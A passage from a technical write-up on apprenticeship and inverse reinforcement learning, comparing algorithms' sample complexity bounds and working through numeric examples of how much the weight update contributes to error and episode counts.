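|---|---|---|---|---|
| Syed and Schapire, dead state | Multiplicative | $\lvert S\rvert^3\lvert A\rvert/\varepsilon^3$ | None | Shortfall in value |
| Shani and colleagues | Gradient step, then trimming | $H^3\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ | $H^4\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert/\varepsilon^2$ | Shortfall in value |
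| Li and colleagues | Follow-the-regularised-leader | $\sigma_E^2/\varepsilon^2+1/\varepsilon$ | $(1+\sigma^2)/\varepsilon^2+1/\varepsilon$ | Shortfall in value |
| *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* | Projected gradient | $1/\varepsilon$ | None, known environment | Excess relative entropy |
| Zhou and colleagues | Mirror descent with shrinking steps | $1/\varepsilon$ | $1/\varepsilon$ | Gap in the penalised game |

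All the methods for large environments restrict more than the reward. Viano and colleagues prove that some such restriction is necessary, because knowing a small set that contains the true reward is not enough in general, even if the apprentice can query the expert. If it can, knowing a set that contains the expert's value function is enough, and their algorithm then needs on the order of $1/\varepsilon^4$ queries.

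### How much does the weight update still matter?

In the proof for OAL, most of the weight regret comes from errors in the estimated transitions, which distort the weight player's estimate of where the apprentice goes. The weight update itself contributes only $\sqrt{H^2|S||A|K}$, which is smaller by a factor of $H\sqrt{|S|}$.

In an example with 100 states, four actions and ten steps, total cost ranges from 0 to 10. With 100 million episodes and 100,000 recordings, the leading terms per episode are as follows.

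| Source of error | Leading term | Size |
|---|---|---|
| Policy regret | $\sqrt{H^4\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert/K}$ | 2 |
| Model error in the weight regret | $\sqrt{H^4\lvert S\rvert^2\lvert A\rvert/K}$ | 2 |
| Weight update | $\sqrt{H^2\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert/K}$ | 0.02 |
| Expert recordings | $\sqrt{H^3\lvert S\rvert\lvert A\rvert/m}$ | 2 |

Even a perfect weight update would lower the total by only about 0.3%. The exact percentage means little because these are upper bounds without their constants, but the difference has a general cause. After each episode, the weight player can calculate how every possible cost function would have scored, while the policy player learns only about the states it visited.

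The table also shows when to stop collecting experience. The exploration and recording terms are equal when $K=H|S|m$, or 1,000 episodes per recording in this example. Beyond that point, the recording term is larger, and more episodes do not reduce it.

The amount of expert data needed depends far more on the set of allowed weights than on the update or its step size. OAL's costs form a box with $2^{H|S||A|}$ corners, and estimates from the recordings must be accurate at all of them. If the designer can name ten features, each between 0 and 1, and the weights on them sum to one, the set has only ten corners. By Hoeffding's inequality and the union bound, keeping $\Delta$ below 1 with 95% confidence takes about 139,000 recordings for the box and 300 for the ten features.

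The update matters again when the environment has little randomness, because the 1 in the numerator of Li and colleagues' formula for $K$ comes from the weight player and remains when the variance is zero. The next table uses $C=100$.

| Variance $\sigma^2$ | Target error | Episodes for learning the environment and reward | Episodes for the weight update |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.01 | 260,000 | 10,000 |
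| 0 | 0.01 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| 0 | 0.001 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 |

In the last row, the weight update accounts for 91% of the episodes because MB-AIL changes the weights only once per episode. In principle, an apprentice with a model of the environment could play many rounds of the game inside the model before acting again, as MWAL does with the dead-state model. Reducing the weight player's error would then take computing time instead of experience.

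The choice of update still makes a large difference to computing time. With 10,000 features, the earlier bound on the number of planning runs is over 500 times as large for Blackwell's rule as for the exponential update with its larger step size. An apprentice that solves the game again whenever its model changes would have to repeat the planning runs each time.
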